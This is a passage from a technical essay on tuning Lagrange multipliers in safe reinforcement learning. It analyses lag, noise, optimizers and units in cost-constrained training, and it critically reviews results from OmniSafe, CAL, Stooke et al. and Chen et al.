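To first order, the lag reduces the damping from a to a − η_λτ. While cost is falling, the old estimate is higher than the true cost, so λ keeps rising for too long. When cost rises again, the estimate is too low and λ keeps falling for too long.

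Simultaneous updates are the special case with a delay of one update (τ = 1). The damping then disappears at η_λ = a, which is the limit found earlier.

In the one-dimensional example with η_λ = 0.005, the approximation predicts that all damping is lost at a delay of τ = 0.02/0.005 = 4 updates. Solving the delayed equation exactly gives about 4.3. The next table repeats the earlier fast-multiplier run, which starts when the cost reaches 25 and λ is still zero.

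| | No lag | Lag of 2 | Lag of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First peak above the limit | 14.9 | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Dip below the limit | 5.1 | 10.6 | 19.3 |
| Second peak above the limit | 1.7 | 6.4 | 18.4 |
| Highest λ (λ* is 0.7) | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.37 |

Without lag, this multiplier was the best of the three in the previous section by most measures. With a lag of 4, the cost swings between about 6 and 45 and hardly settles. With a lag of 5, the swings grow until λ falls to zero.

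Raising the policy step size η_θ reduced ringing when there was no lag, but it helps much less with lag because η_θ does not appear in a − η_λτ. For a pure delay, the exact value of η_λ at which the swings stop dying out always lies between a/τ, for a very slow policy, and 1.57a/τ, for a policy that responds at once. Timescale separation therefore prevents this instability only if the separation comes from a small η_λ.

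The case of an instant response can be worked out by hand. The violation is then (λ* − λ)/a, so the distance u from λ to λ* follows

u′(t) = −(η_λ/a) u(t − τ)

Trying a plain decay, u = exp(−rt), requires η_λ/a = r × exp(−rτ). The right-hand side is never larger than 1/(eτ), where e is here the number 2.718. A decay without overshoot is thus possible only if

η_λτ/a ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

Beyond that, λ overshoots and oscillates. The oscillation neither grows nor shrinks when its full cycle takes exactly four times the lag, which happens at

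η_λτ/a = π/2 ≈ 1.57

With a lag of 4 and a = 0.02, λ starts to overshoot at η_λ = 0.0018 and becomes unstable at 0.0079, above which its swings grow. λ never overshot when the timescales were completely separated and the cost estimate was current.

Exponential smoothing is less destabilizing than a pure delay with the same average lag, because part of each new estimate reaches λ immediately. With smoothing, the swings die out as long as η_λ is below a/τ + η_θa². For β = 0.95 in the example, this limit on η_λ is 0.0031, compared with 0.0013 for a pure delay of 19 updates. A window average behaves almost exactly like a pure delay.

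If the curvature a is a tenth of its usual value, all these limits on η_λ for a pure delay fall by about a factor of ten. Even a short lag could therefore remove the little damping there is on a task like Button.

### How noise moves the multiplier

Suppose the total cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 55, which is plausible for a task where most episodes have low costs and a few have very high ones. The average over 30 episodes then has a standard deviation σ of 55/√30, or about 10. If the limit is 25, this estimate will often fall on the wrong side of it.

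If the policy responds at once, each update shrinks the distance between λ and λ* by a fraction η_λ/a and adds a random error of size η_λσ. The variance of λ settles where these two effects balance, which gives

standard deviation of λ ≈ σ√(η_λa/2)

Since the cost moves by 1/a for each unit of λ, the cost wanders by

standard deviation of cost ≈ σ√(η_λ/(2a))

| η_λ | Wander of λ, instant policy | Wander of λ, η_θ = 5 | Wander of cost |
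|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 1.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.13 | 3.5 |

A slower policy makes λ fluctuate more but doesn't change how much the cost fluctuates. The cost fluctuates more when the curvature is smaller. With a = 0.002, it would fluctuate by about 11 units at η_λ = 0.005.

Noise of this kind does not change the average cost as long as λ stays well above zero. Because λ cannot drift forever, its increases and decreases must cancel, so the violations average zero. The last policy of the run may still be several units over the limit.

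Noise does shift the average λ when the constraint is slack. Suppose the reward-maximizing policy has a cost of 20, so λ* is zero, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. With η_λ = 0.005, half the updates have an apparent violation of 5 and raise λ by 0.025, while the other half have an apparent violation of −15 and lower it by 0.075. But if λ is already at zero, the projection discards the decrease and keeps the next increase.

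If the cost stayed at 20, λ would average about 0.03 instead of zero. Given the curvature in the example, this could lower the cost by up to 1.5 units unnecessarily. The bias is proportional to η_λ, so a smaller multiplier step reduces it. The bias also grows as the cost approaches the limit, because more of the estimates then exceed the limit.

The loss of reward in this example is tiny. It could matter more in a task with very noisy costs, such as one where a rare accident adds hundreds of units to an episode's cost.

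### Choosing a window and a multiplier step

Averaging over a window of w independent cost estimates divides the standard deviation σ of the estimate by √w but adds a lag of (w − 1)/2 updates. For example, a window of 9 reduces σ from 10 to 3.3 and adds a lag of 4 updates.

Averaging the estimates over a window makes λ move more smoothly from one update to the next, but over a long stretch λ varies about as much as before, because the multiplier update already sums the estimates. With a nine-estimate window, each estimate enters λ nine times with weight η_λ/9 instead of once with weight η_λ, so its total contribution is the same. In continuous time, if the policy responds instantly to λ, exponential smoothing leaves the long-run variance of λ exactly unchanged.

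The lag also removes damping, which makes the cost wander more. To first order, its standard deviation becomes

σ√(η_λ/(2(a − η_λτ)))

where σ is still the noise in a single estimate, before averaging.

If an engineer keeps the window of 9 and accepts losing a quarter of the damping, η_λτ must equal a/4 = 0.005. With τ = 4, the multiplier step is then 0.00125.

| | η_λ = 0.005, no window | η_λ = 0.005, window of 9 | η_λ = 0.00125, window of 9 | η_λ = 0.00125, no window |
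|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the estimate fed to λ | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Lag | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Remaining damping, a − η_λτ | 0.02 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Noise in one update of λ | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.0125 |
| Wander of cost | 3.5 | swings hardly decay | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Least violation needed to raise λ from 0 to 0.7 | 140 | 140 | 560 | 560 |

The cost is steadier in the third column than in the first because the multiplier step is smaller. Removing the window at that step size makes the cost slightly steadier still. However, the smaller step means λ needs four times as much violation to reach λ*, as the last row shows.

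Averaging estimates over a window is more useful when the constraint is slack. With a true cost of 20, a limit of 25 and normally distributed noise, a single estimate exceeds the limit 31% of the time. The mean of nine estimates exceeds it 7% of the time, so λ stays at zero much more often with averaging. Averaging also helps if the multiplier depends directly on the latest estimate or its rate of change, as under derivative control.

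Collecting more episodes for each update reduces σ without adding lag, but it yields fewer updates from the same amount of data. If the engineer doubles the number of episodes per update and doubles η_λ to keep λ moving at the same pace per episode, η_λσ² stays the same and the cost fluctuates as much as before.

### The windows in released code

The lag in a published experiment depends on code that papers rarely describe. OmniSafe's PPO-Lag algorithm updates λ using the mean episode cost from the program's logger. If the logger has a window length, it keeps only the most recent values, carrying them across iterations; otherwise it clears the values after every iteration, which OmniSafe calls an epoch.

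The window counts episodes, not updates, so the same setting can produce very different lags. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a guide to running its benchmarks, the default epoch has 20,000 steps, for runs of about 10 million steps. For runs of about one million steps, the guide recommends epochs of 2,048 steps. Here is what a window of 100 episodes would do in each case, with a single environment and episodes of 1,000 steps:

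| | 20,000 steps per epoch | 2,048 steps per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Finished episodes per epoch | 20 | 2 |
| Epochs covered by the window | 5 | 50 |
| Lag | 2 updates | 24.5 updates |
| a/τ in the one-dimensional example | 0.01 | 0.0008 |

Shortening the epoch thus lowers the safe range for η_λ by a factor of about twelve, even though the window and the task are the same. The window starts empty, so early estimates are fresh and the lag grows as it fills. Filling it takes 50 updates in the second case, and cost may first peak during that time.

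OmniSafe records an episode's cost only if the episode ends or reaches its time limit. When an epoch cuts an episode short, its steps still contribute to policy training, but its cost doesn't affect λ. With 2,048 steps per epoch, this leaves out the costs of only 48 steps. When episodes vary in length, the recorded costs overrepresent short episodes, because long ones are more likely to be unfinished. If no episode has finished yet, the mean cost is undefined, and PPO-Lag stops with an error.

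These details apply to any paper that uses these algorithms. Spoor and colleagues, for instance, trained with OmniSafe's PPO-Lag for 35 million steps per run. A study that reports η_λ should ideally also report the window and the number of episodes per update, because readers cannot calculate the lag without them.

Safe RLHF applies the same idea to language models, with a learned cost for harmful responses. One configuration averages the costs of the last 128 responses and uses a training batch size of 16 per device. If each update adds 16 new costs, the window covers eight updates and the average lags by 3.5 updates. Smoothing this average again would add to the lag.

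The same configuration sets a separate parameter, the multiplier's update delay, to zero. This parameter controls how many steps λ stays at its initial value at the start of training. It doesn't add measurement lag, because once λ starts updating, it uses estimates of the usual age. OmniSafe's off-policy SAC-Lag similarly keeps λ fixed during its warm-up epochs. A delayed start leaves early violations unpenalized, but it doesn't reduce the damping afterwards.

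### When the estimate is too low on average

Noise averages out over many updates, but a systematic error does not. If the estimate is always 10 units too low, λ stops rising when the estimated cost is 25 and the true cost is 35. In the one-dimensional example, λ then settles at 0.5 instead of 0.7. A smaller η_λ, a longer window or more training does not change this.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that off-policy methods have this problem. They start with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, with a multiplier λ added. A cost critic estimates the discounted future cost of each action, and when λ is positive, the policy learns to prefer actions with low estimates.

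This preference favors actions whose costs the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. A policy that picks the lower estimate gets an 8 three times out of four, so the estimated cost of its choice averages 9, while the true cost is still 10. The critic then learns from its own estimates for later states, so the error spreads to earlier states, where it can accumulate. Reusing old data makes the errors larger, because the replay buffer may contain few examples of what the current policy does.

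Errors in reward estimates do less harm, because a policy can improve as long as the reward critic ranks the actions correctly. The multiplier update compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so the estimate's magnitude matters.

With an ordinary multiplier step, an error of one unit in the cost estimate changes λ by only η_λ per update and shifts the final cost by one unit. Wu and colleagues claim that even a slight error can produce a completely wrong λ, because the best λ for a fixed policy is infinite when the cost is just above the limit and zero when it is just below. That would be true if the program minimized over λ completely at every update.

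Wu and colleagues ran SAC-Lag on two tasks and compared the critic's cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes under the current policy. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agents satisfied the constraint poorly.

Their remedy is to train several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. The policy and λ then use a deliberately high estimate:

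cost estimate = mean of the critics + k × standard deviation of the critics

If four critics predict 18, 20, 22 and 24, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Adding k = 0.5 standard deviations, the value Wu and colleagues used on all tasks but one, gives an estimate of 22.1. The critics' predictions vary most for unfamiliar behaviour, so the added margin is largest there and should shrink as data accumulates. The full method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), also adds a quadratic penalty on violations to damp oscillation, as Platt and Barr did.

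CAL was tested on five Safety Gym tasks and on simulated robots with a speed limit, using six random seeds. It trained for 100,000 to 500,000 steps, compared with 5 million for the on-policy methods. CAL earned about as much reward as the best on-policy methods, with far fewer violations during training, and clearly outperformed three other off-policy methods over the same number of steps.

CAL performs 20 gradient updates per environment step on most tasks, more than the other off-policy methods use by default. When Wu and colleagues gave the other methods more updates on two tasks, their reward improved but their constraint satisfaction did not, so the number of updates alone does not seem to explain CAL's advantage. In CAL's pseudocode, λ also changes at every gradient update, which amounts to 20,000 changes during a 1,000-step episode. Updating λ this often would not be sensible with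 episode totals, which is one attraction of using a critic. The paper's settings list step sizes for the policy and critics but none for λ.

Tests that vary only k show the effect of the high estimate. With k = 0, violations increased significantly, and on two of the three tasks the final policy did not satisfy the constraint. A k that was too large reduced reward. In a separate test, removing the quadratic penalty caused severe oscillation, so a better estimate alone did not make training stable.

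These tests don't quite prove that underestimation caused the violations. Raising the estimate has the same effect as lowering the cost limit, which would reduce violations even if the critic were accurate. The comparison with test episodes is better evidence, but it also shows a weakness of the remedy. On one Safety Gym button task, even the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to costs being too rare for the critics to learn quickly. When all the critics fail to predict the same rare accident, their estimates are similar, so the margin is small.

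A trial on an advertising platform combined bias with a very long delay. The policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on investment. It ran unchanged for a week at a time, with updates from stored data between weeks. The table gives total advertiser payments (rescaled for confidentiality) and the rate at which bidding missed the target. CUP projects the policy back towards the constraint after each improvement, and SAC-PIDLag is SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier.

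| Week | CAL | CUP | SAC-PIDLag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 656, 30.6% | 433, 31.9% | 368, 32.3% |
| 2 | 373, 23.0% | 117, 22.6% | 105, 25.8% |
| 3 | 209, 18.2% | 59, 20.9% | 30, 23.1% |
| 4 | 226, 17.3% | 96, 19.5% | 58, 23.1% |

Of the five methods tested, CAL brought in the highest payments every week and had the lowest violation rate in the last two weeks. Its advantage on the constraint was modest, though, and it still missed the target 17% of the time after four weeks. The trial included only a handful of policy updates, so we can learn little from it about how λ behaves.

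*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also attributes the poor safety of off-policy multiplier methods to underestimated costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) calls underestimation the primary cause of violations during training, for methods with and without a multiplier. It proposes adding a cost, based on a memory of dangerous situations, to steer the policy away from them.

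The wider claim is doubtful for methods that update λ from measured episode costs. Even with exact costs, the agent violates the limit while λ rises from zero, and correcting a critic would not make λ rise faster.

Updating λ from measured costs is a simpler way to remove its bias. OmniSafe's SAC-Lag trains the policy with a cost critic but updates λ from logged episode costs. If the critic underestimates the cost by 10 units, λ keeps rising until the measured cost meets the limit, provided that a higher λ still makes the policy safer. Wu and colleagues did not include this variant in their ablations. The drawback is that an episode's cost is known only when the episode ends, which can mean a lag of hundreds of updates for an off-policy agent, so this variant needs a correspondingly small η_λ.

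## What sets the effective step size in code

So far, η_λ has simply multiplied the violation and η_θ the policy gradient. The learning rates in a configuration file rarely work that way. How far λ and the policy move also depends on the optimizer, the units of reward and cost, the current size of λ and the number of policy steps per multiplier update. The ratio of the configured learning rates is therefore a poor guide to damping.

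### Plain ascent and Adam

OmniSafe's guide gives the multiplier update as plain gradient ascent, but its code updates λ with whichever PyTorch optimizer the configuration specifies. The default configuration for PPO-Lag uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.035.

Adam is the usual optimizer for neural networks. It divides a running average of the gradients by the root of a running average of their squares. For the multiplier, the gradient is the violation, so the update becomes

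λ ← max(0, λ + learning rate × average violation / root-mean-square violation)

By default, Adam gives a new violation a weight of 0.1 in the numerator's average and gives its square a weight of 0.001 in the denominator's. It also corrects both averages for starting at zero. On the first update, each average depends on only one violation, so λ moves by 0.035 whether that violation is 35 or 0.35.

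Here is the one-dimensional example under both rules, starting from a cost of 60 and λ = 0:

| | Plain ascent at 0.035 | Adam at 0.035 |
|---|---|---|
| First change in λ | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| Updates until λ exceeds 0.7 (λ*) | 1 | 22 |
| Updates until cost falls below the limit | 4 | 31 |
| Highest λ | 3.07 | 1.00 |
| Lowest cost (limit 25) | 0.7 | 13.1 |

Adam behaves like plain ascent with a step of 0.035 divided by the root-mean-square violation so far. In this run that step is 0.001 at first and about 0.0018 after 50 updates. It keeps rising as smaller violations bring the average down, whereas the classical proofs use steps that shrink over time. If the true cost stays near the limit and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10, the step settles near 0.0035, seven times the value at which oscillation begins in the example.

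Adam's average of past violations also adds lag. It gives each new value a weight of 0.1, which is exponential smoothing with β = 0.9 and produces a lag of nine updates. In the run above, cost falls below the limit at update 31, but λ keeps rising until update 40.

With this much smoothing, the swings in the example no longer die out once the effective multiplier step exceeds about 0.0047. Adam reaches that step when the root-mean-square violation falls to about 7.5. Larger swings then raise this average and shrink the step again. Without noise, a long run should settle into a permanent swing with a typical violation of 7 or 8 units, and a learning rate ten times smaller would make the swing about ten times smaller. Noise in the cost estimates also raises the average, which keeps the step smaller.

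A consequence that matters more for safety is that, early in training, Adam responds no faster to a violation of 500 than to a violation of 5. After a long period of small gradients it can move λ faster, because its average of squared gradients is then small, but even a sudden and lasting violation raises λ by at most six or seven times the learning rate per update. This limit protects λ from an outlier batch but also delays the response to a real emergency, so whether it is good depends on the cost being constrained.

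Spoor and colleagues list a multiplier learning rate of 0.035 for their PPO-Lag runs but don't name the optimizer. Anyone who uses that rate with plain ascent, as in the guide's formula, will run a very different experiment.

FSRL, a library for safe reinforcement learning that Chen and colleagues used, computes λ directly from the current violation, the running sum of violations and the latest rise in cost, without an adaptive optimizer. The default gains on these terms are 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 respectively, and only the gain on the running sum is comparable to η_λ. A violation of 35 adds 0.0175 to λ through the running sum, which is half of Adam's first step. It adds another 1.75 through the current-violation term, but that amount disappears when the violation ends.

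### Units of reward and cost

Multiplying every reward by ρ leaves the best compliant policy unchanged but multiplies λ* by ρ, because λ* is measured in reward per unit of cost. Stooke and colleagues point out that the initial λ and all the gains of the multiplier update must also be multiplied by ρ to keep the run the same. Multiplying the costs and the limit by c divides λ* by c. Under plain ascent, each violation also moves λ c times further, so the step size must be divided by c² to compensate.

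| Change | λ* | Plain multiplier step for the same run | Adam learning rate for the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards × ρ | × ρ | × ρ | × ρ |
| Costs and limit × c | ÷ c | ÷ c² | ÷ c |

For example, suppose a new version of an environment assigns a cost of 10 to an unsafe step instead of 1. With the configuration unchanged, a plain multiplier moves 100 times faster relative to what the task needs, and an Adam multiplier moves ten times faster. In the top row, a plain policy gradient would also need its step divided by ρ, but Adam on the policy cancels that factor.

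Stooke and colleagues propose rescaling the cost gradient so that the same settings suit every reward scale. Their policy gradient is

(1 − u)∇J_R − u × s × ∇J_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ) and s = |∇J_R| / |∇J_C|

The factor s is the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, smoothed over recent iterations. At λ = 1, reward and cost then contribute equally to the policy update, whatever their units.

They tested the rescaling on a simple Safety Gym navigation task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, adding a term for the current violation to the multiplier update. Without the rescaling, the three runs differed greatly. With rewards ten times larger, training went as if the multiplier's gains were ten times smaller, and λ had not reached its full value when the run ended. With the rescaling, the three runs were nearly identical. In the appendix, they repeated the test with integral control alone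 and on a harder task with a four-legged robot, with similar results. They also confirmed the scaling rule directly there, since without rescaling, a multiplier step of 0.1 with rewards × 10 behaved like 0.01 with unscaled rewards and 0.001 with rewards × 0.1.

Another version replaced the gradient lengths with how much each objective alone would change the policy's action probabilities. This also worked, but the runs matched less closely.

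In theory, the method has the drawback of removing the damping from the curvature. In the one-dimensional example, s equals the slope of the reward curve at the current cost, so the policy moves in proportion to that slope times (1 − 2u). Any λ below 1 then drives the cost towards 60 and any λ above 1 pushes it down without end, so the policy response jumps at λ = 1.

This does not seem to happen in real training. Spoor and colleagues applied the same rescaling to all their runs, and their fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 still produced a gradual trade-off between reward and cost, with a best λ that varied widely between tasks. This is probably because sampling noise makes up much of the length of an estimated gradient, so the ratio s changes little as the policy settles and mostly converts between units. Smoothing s would also help keep it steady. The multipliers in that study are in rescaled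 units, so an engineer cannot copy them into a program that lacks the rescaling.

### Policy steps that shrink as λ grows

The policy gradient is ∇J_R − λ∇J_C, so under plain gradient ascent a larger λ means a larger policy step. Stooke and colleagues warn that a large λ can change the policy so much that learning becomes unstable. They divide the whole gradient by 1 + λ, making it a weighted average of the reward gradient and the negative cost gradient. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrange Algorithms*, the library's version of TRPO, a trust-region method, divides its advantages by the same factor. FSRL also includes this division in its loss.

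Dividing the policy gradient by 1 + λ multiplies the step-size ratio by 1 + λ. In the one-dimensional example at λ = 0.7, the policy step falls from 5 to 2.9. A multiplier step of 0.0005, which would otherwise be at the edge of oscillation, gives a damping ratio of 0.77 and some ringing. On a task where λ* is 9, the step-size ratio equals the configured value at λ = 0 and is ten times that value near the solution.

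If Adam updates the policy, it cancels most of this effect because it divides by the typical size of recent gradients. The division by 1 + λ then matters mainly while λ is changing faster than Adam's running averages adjust.

Chen and colleagues adjust the policy learning rate itself. They assume that the gradient of the Lagrangian can change by at most L(λ) = L_R + λL_C per unit of distance in the policy weights, where L_R and L_C are the corresponding limits for reward and cost. Together with their strong convexity assumption, whose constant is μ, this gives two upper bounds on the error left after a policy step, and each bound has its own best step size:

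- One bound depends on the step η through L(λ)η² − η, which is smallest at η = 1/(2L(λ)). This rate is inverse-linear in λ.
- The other depends on it through L(λ)²η² − μη, which is smallest at η = μ/(2L(λ)²). This rate is inverse-quadratic.

Nobody knows L_R, L_C or μ for a neural network, so the practical versions replace them with hand-chosen constants. For PPO, the rates are 0.001/(λ + 3) and 0.015/(λ + 6)².

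| λ | Inverse-linear rate | Inverse-quadratic rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00033 | 0.00042 |
| 1 | 0.00025 | 0.00031 |
| 5 | 0.00013 | 0.00012 |

The idea was motivated by a small experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive along a track under a speed limit, with λ fixed at 1 or 5 and five runs per setting. At λ = 1, a policy rate of 0.0006 did better than 0.0003, which left the cost above its limit of 10. At λ = 5, the lower rate did better. The inverse-linear formula also halves the rate between λ = 1 and λ = 5. But the experiment tested only two values of λ and two rates on one task, so it can show that the best rate falls as λ rises but not how fast it falls.

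The main experiments used four tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, another suite of simulated robots. In each task, a ball or a car either runs along a track or drives in circles. The experiments compared the adaptive rates with constant rates of 0.0001, 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.001. With PPO, both adaptive rates beat every constant rate on the two circle tasks, but the best constant rate did about as well as they did on the two track tasks. The rate of 0.0001 did worst on all four tasks because learning was slow, while 0.001 caused large fluctuations or a worse average result than 0.0005. With DDPG, an off-policy method, the adaptive rates again matched or beat the best constant rate, and no constant rate worked on all four tasks.

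Chen and colleagues then multiplied each rule by factors from 0.2 to 4 on the car's track task, to test how much careful tuning each one needs. The constant rule starts from 0.00025. Each cell gives the average return and then the average cost:

| Factor | Constant | Inverse-linear | Inverse-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 421, 9.6 | 502, 8.8 | 514, 11.5 |
| 0.32 | 493, 7.7 | 511, 11.5 | 510, 8.9 |
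| 0.4 | 510, 9.2 | 526, 18.4 | 520, 8.0 |
| 1 | 538, 12.5 | 538, 9.98 | 545, 13.4 |
| 1.6 | 545, 15.2 | 548, 14.3 | 548, 16.0 |
| 2.4 | 540, 10.02 | 528, 4.7 | 542, 8.3 |
| 3.2 | 536, 6.4 | 545, 10.7 | 538, 5.7 |
| 4 | 530, 1.3 | 534, 9.6 | 534, 7.7 |

The table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the adaptive rules outperform a constant rate over a wide range. The constant rate and the inverse-quadratic rule each met the limit of 10 at five of the eight factors, and the inverse-linear rule met it at four. The best compliant returns were 536, 542 and 538 respectively, a difference of about 1%. Over all factors, the inverse-quadratic rule's average return was 17 higher than the constant rate's, but most of that gap came from the factor of 0.2, and without that row it is about 6.

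The gap could also arise simply because the adaptive rules use higher rates. Below λ = 1, both adaptive rates are higher than the constant rate they start from, and the constant rule did badly at small rates. The comparison would be more convincing with a constant rate equal to the average adaptive rate in each run. Changing the number added to λ in each formula by 10% or 20% had little effect on return, but the average cost varied between 5.8 and 13.3.

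A policy learning rate that falls with λ has the same drawback for damping as dividing by 1 + λ. Between λ = 0 and λ = 5, the inverse-linear rule slows the policy by a factor of 2.7 and leaves the multiplier unchanged, so the ratio of multiplier to policy step size rises by the same factor. The growing curvature of the Lagrangian may compensate for this, since the rule is meant to offset that growth. Chen and colleagues used the same multiplier gains throughout, so their experiments don't isolate the effect.

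### The form of λ, its limits and its timing

Some programs keep λ positive without projection by storing a different number, p, and computing λ from it. Safety Starter Agents, the code that OpenAI released with Safety Gym, uses the softplus function, λ = log(1 + e^p), and updates p with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. A small change in p changes λ by 1 − e^(−λ) times as much. That factor is 0.95 at λ = 3 and about 0.1 at λ = 0.1, so the multiplier changes more slowly as it approaches zero. Plain gradient ascent on p applies the factor twice, once in the gradient for p and once in the conversion back to λ. At λ = 0.1, this makes the effective step less than a hundredth of the configured one.

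Storing the logarithm of λ makes the steps proportional to λ. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.035, λ grows by at most about 3.5% per early update. Starting from 0.001, it would take about 187 updates to reach 0.7, compared with 20 when Adam updates λ directly. But multiplying the rewards by 10 delays λ by only about 66 updates and leaves its relative speed near λ* unchanged.

In the logarithmic form, the stored number keeps falling while the constraint is slack, even after λ is close to zero, and it must climb all the way back when violations return. After 200 slack updates with Adam at a learning rate of 0.035, the recovery takes roughly another 200. Projection at zero prevents this build-up, but not completely with Adam, because it resets λ but not Adam's running averages. If the violation has long been −20 and then becomes +20, the average violation stays negative for six updates, so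 λ stays at zero until the seventh.

The starting value of λ matters more when λ moves slowly. Spoor and colleagues start at λ = 1. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.035, λ takes at least 26 early updates to fall to 0.1 and about 257 to rise to 10, out of 1,750 updates in the run. A cap has no effect until λ reaches it. In the one-dimensional example, a cap of 0.5 is below λ* and would hold the cost at 35. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* page lists no upper bound by default, while Spoor and colleagues capped λ at 100 in their runs with PID control.

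Finally, most programs update the policy many times for each change in λ, because PPO goes over each batch of data repeatedly. Spoor and colleagues used 20 passes over 20,000 steps in minibatches of 1,024, which is up to 400 gradient steps per multiplier update. In the one-dimensional example, eight policy steps at a fixed λ close 57% of the gap to the policy response, compared with 10% for one step. This adds damping, just as a larger η_θ would. The gain is limited because PPO restrains how much the policy changes on each batch, and many implementations also stop the passes early once the action probabilities have changed by a set amount. Allowing more passes then has no effect, and the policy's speed depends more on the stopping threshold than on its learning rate.

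### Converting a published configuration

Stooke and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to press buttons, in one setting using integral control with a multiplier step of 0.001. The policy learning rate was 0.0001, so the configured ratio was 10. The published settings also include a cost scaling of 1/10, eight PPO passes with one gradient step each, and the division by 1 + λ.

The conversion below expresses the ratio in the theory's units, where J_R and J_C are totals per episode. It assumes that the scaling applies to both the cost and the limit, and that the policy takes plain gradient steps.

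| Correction | Multiplier step | Policy step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As configured | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Undo the cost scaling (÷ 10²) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Eight policy steps per multiplier update | 0.00001 | 0.0008 | 0.0125 |
| Divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, at λ = 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.025 |
| PPO averages the gradient over 1,000 steps instead of summing it | 0.00001 | 0.0000004 | 25 |

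The final ratio is close to the configured one only by coincidence. Overlooking the averaging would put the calculation off by a factor of 1,000, and overlooking the cost scaling would put it off by a factor of 100. This ratio is also for λ = 1, and at λ = 4.5 it would be about 69.

Even the ratio of 25 cannot be compared directly with the stability limits, because PPO programs usually update the policy with Adam, and the policy step size then no longer multiplies the gradient itself. The limits also depend on the curvature a, which is not in any configuration file.

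A trial run avoids both problems. In the one-dimensional example, oscillation begins at

η_λ = r × a / 4

where r is the fraction of the gap to the policy response that the policy closes per multiplier update. An engineer can estimate r and a by holding λ fixed until cost settles, raising λ, and watching the cost fall. Suppose λ goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and cost eventually drops from 35 to 25, covering half the distance in seven updates. Then a is 0.2/10 = 0.02 and r is about 0.1, so ringing starts near η_λ = 0.0005. These measurements already include the policy's optimizer, its number of passes and all the units. With noisy costs the test needs a large change in λ or several seeds, and the answer holds only near the multipliers the engineer tried.

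## What experiments found when the multiplier step size was varied

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of η_λ directly by training the same agent repeatedly on four Safety Gym tasks, varying only η_λ. A faster multiplier made the cost swings smaller and shorter, but agents earned less reward at the fastest settings. Other experiments varied η_λ in off-policy agents, changed the speed of a different learned component, or compared whole update rules at one setting each.

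### The Safety Gym sweep

The four tasks cover three robots of increasing difficulty:

| Robot | Task | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point | reach goals | 25 |
| Car | press buttons | 50 |
| Four-legged | reach goals, harder version | 50 |
| Four-legged | press buttons | 200 |

An agent trained without a constraint far exceeded all these limits, so the multiplier mattered on every task. Stooke and colleagues varied the multiplier step size, which they call K_I, over at least the range from 0.0001 to 0.1, with four runs per setting and a fixed policy learning rate. They then repeated the sweep with an extra term in the multiplier update.

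This experiment has both noise and measurement lag, unlike the one-dimensional example. Each update used 128 steps from each of 104 copies of the task. A 1,000-step episode therefore spanned about eight updates, and about 13 episodes finished per update. When an episode ended, the costs in its total were on average about four updates old.

Stooke and colleagues scored each run by its total excess over the limit, without letting updates below the limit offset those above it. A setting does well if it has a low total excess and a high return at the end of training.

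The total cannot fall to zero because it comes from noisy estimates. If the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of 55, as in the earlier example, the mean of 13 episodes has a standard deviation of about 15. A policy exactly at the limit would show an average excess of about 6 units per update, which adds up to 18,000 over 40 million steps, or about 3,000 updates. In the one-dimensional example, raising λ to 0.7 with η_λ = 0.0005 takes only 1,400 units of violation. Noise could therefore hide real differences between fast multipliers, though it should not favour one update rule over another.

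### Fast multipliers and lost reward

Reward drops at large K_I even though the cost curves look excellent. To find out why, Stooke and colleagues compared K_I = 0.001 with K_I = 0.1 on the four-legged robot's button task. They tracked λ/(1 + λ), the weight on cost in the policy update, over the first 500 updates. At K_I = 0.1 this weight jumped between its extremes.

The published settings suggest how large the jumps were. The program divides costs by 10. If it also divides the limit by 10, then at K_I = 0.1 a cost 100 units over the limit raises λ by 1 in a single update, which takes the weight on cost from zero to one half. At K_I = 0.001, the same excess raises λ by only 0.01.

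Stooke and colleagues conclude that the jumps in λ probably caused the loss of reward. When the weight on cost is close to 1, reward has almost no effect on the policy update, so the agent learns the task only in the remaining updates. A steadier λ lets it learn from reward in every update.

Another possible explanation for the lost reward is that an agent held near its cost limit from the start gets little experience of behaviour that is both costly and rewarding, which it may need to learn the task. The same experiment provides some evidence against this. A third group of runs kept K_I at 0.001 and added a term for the current violation. This also removed most of the cost oscillation, but the return stayed high. The comparison is imperfect because K_I = 0.1 removed the oscillation more completely, but tight control of cost does not seem to be enough to explain the lost reward.

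### Adding a term for the current violation

The extra term changes the multiplier to

λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × sum of past violations)

With K_P = 0, this is ordinary integral control. The added proportional term responds immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. Stooke and colleagues tested K_P = 0.25 and K_P = 1 over the same range of K_I.

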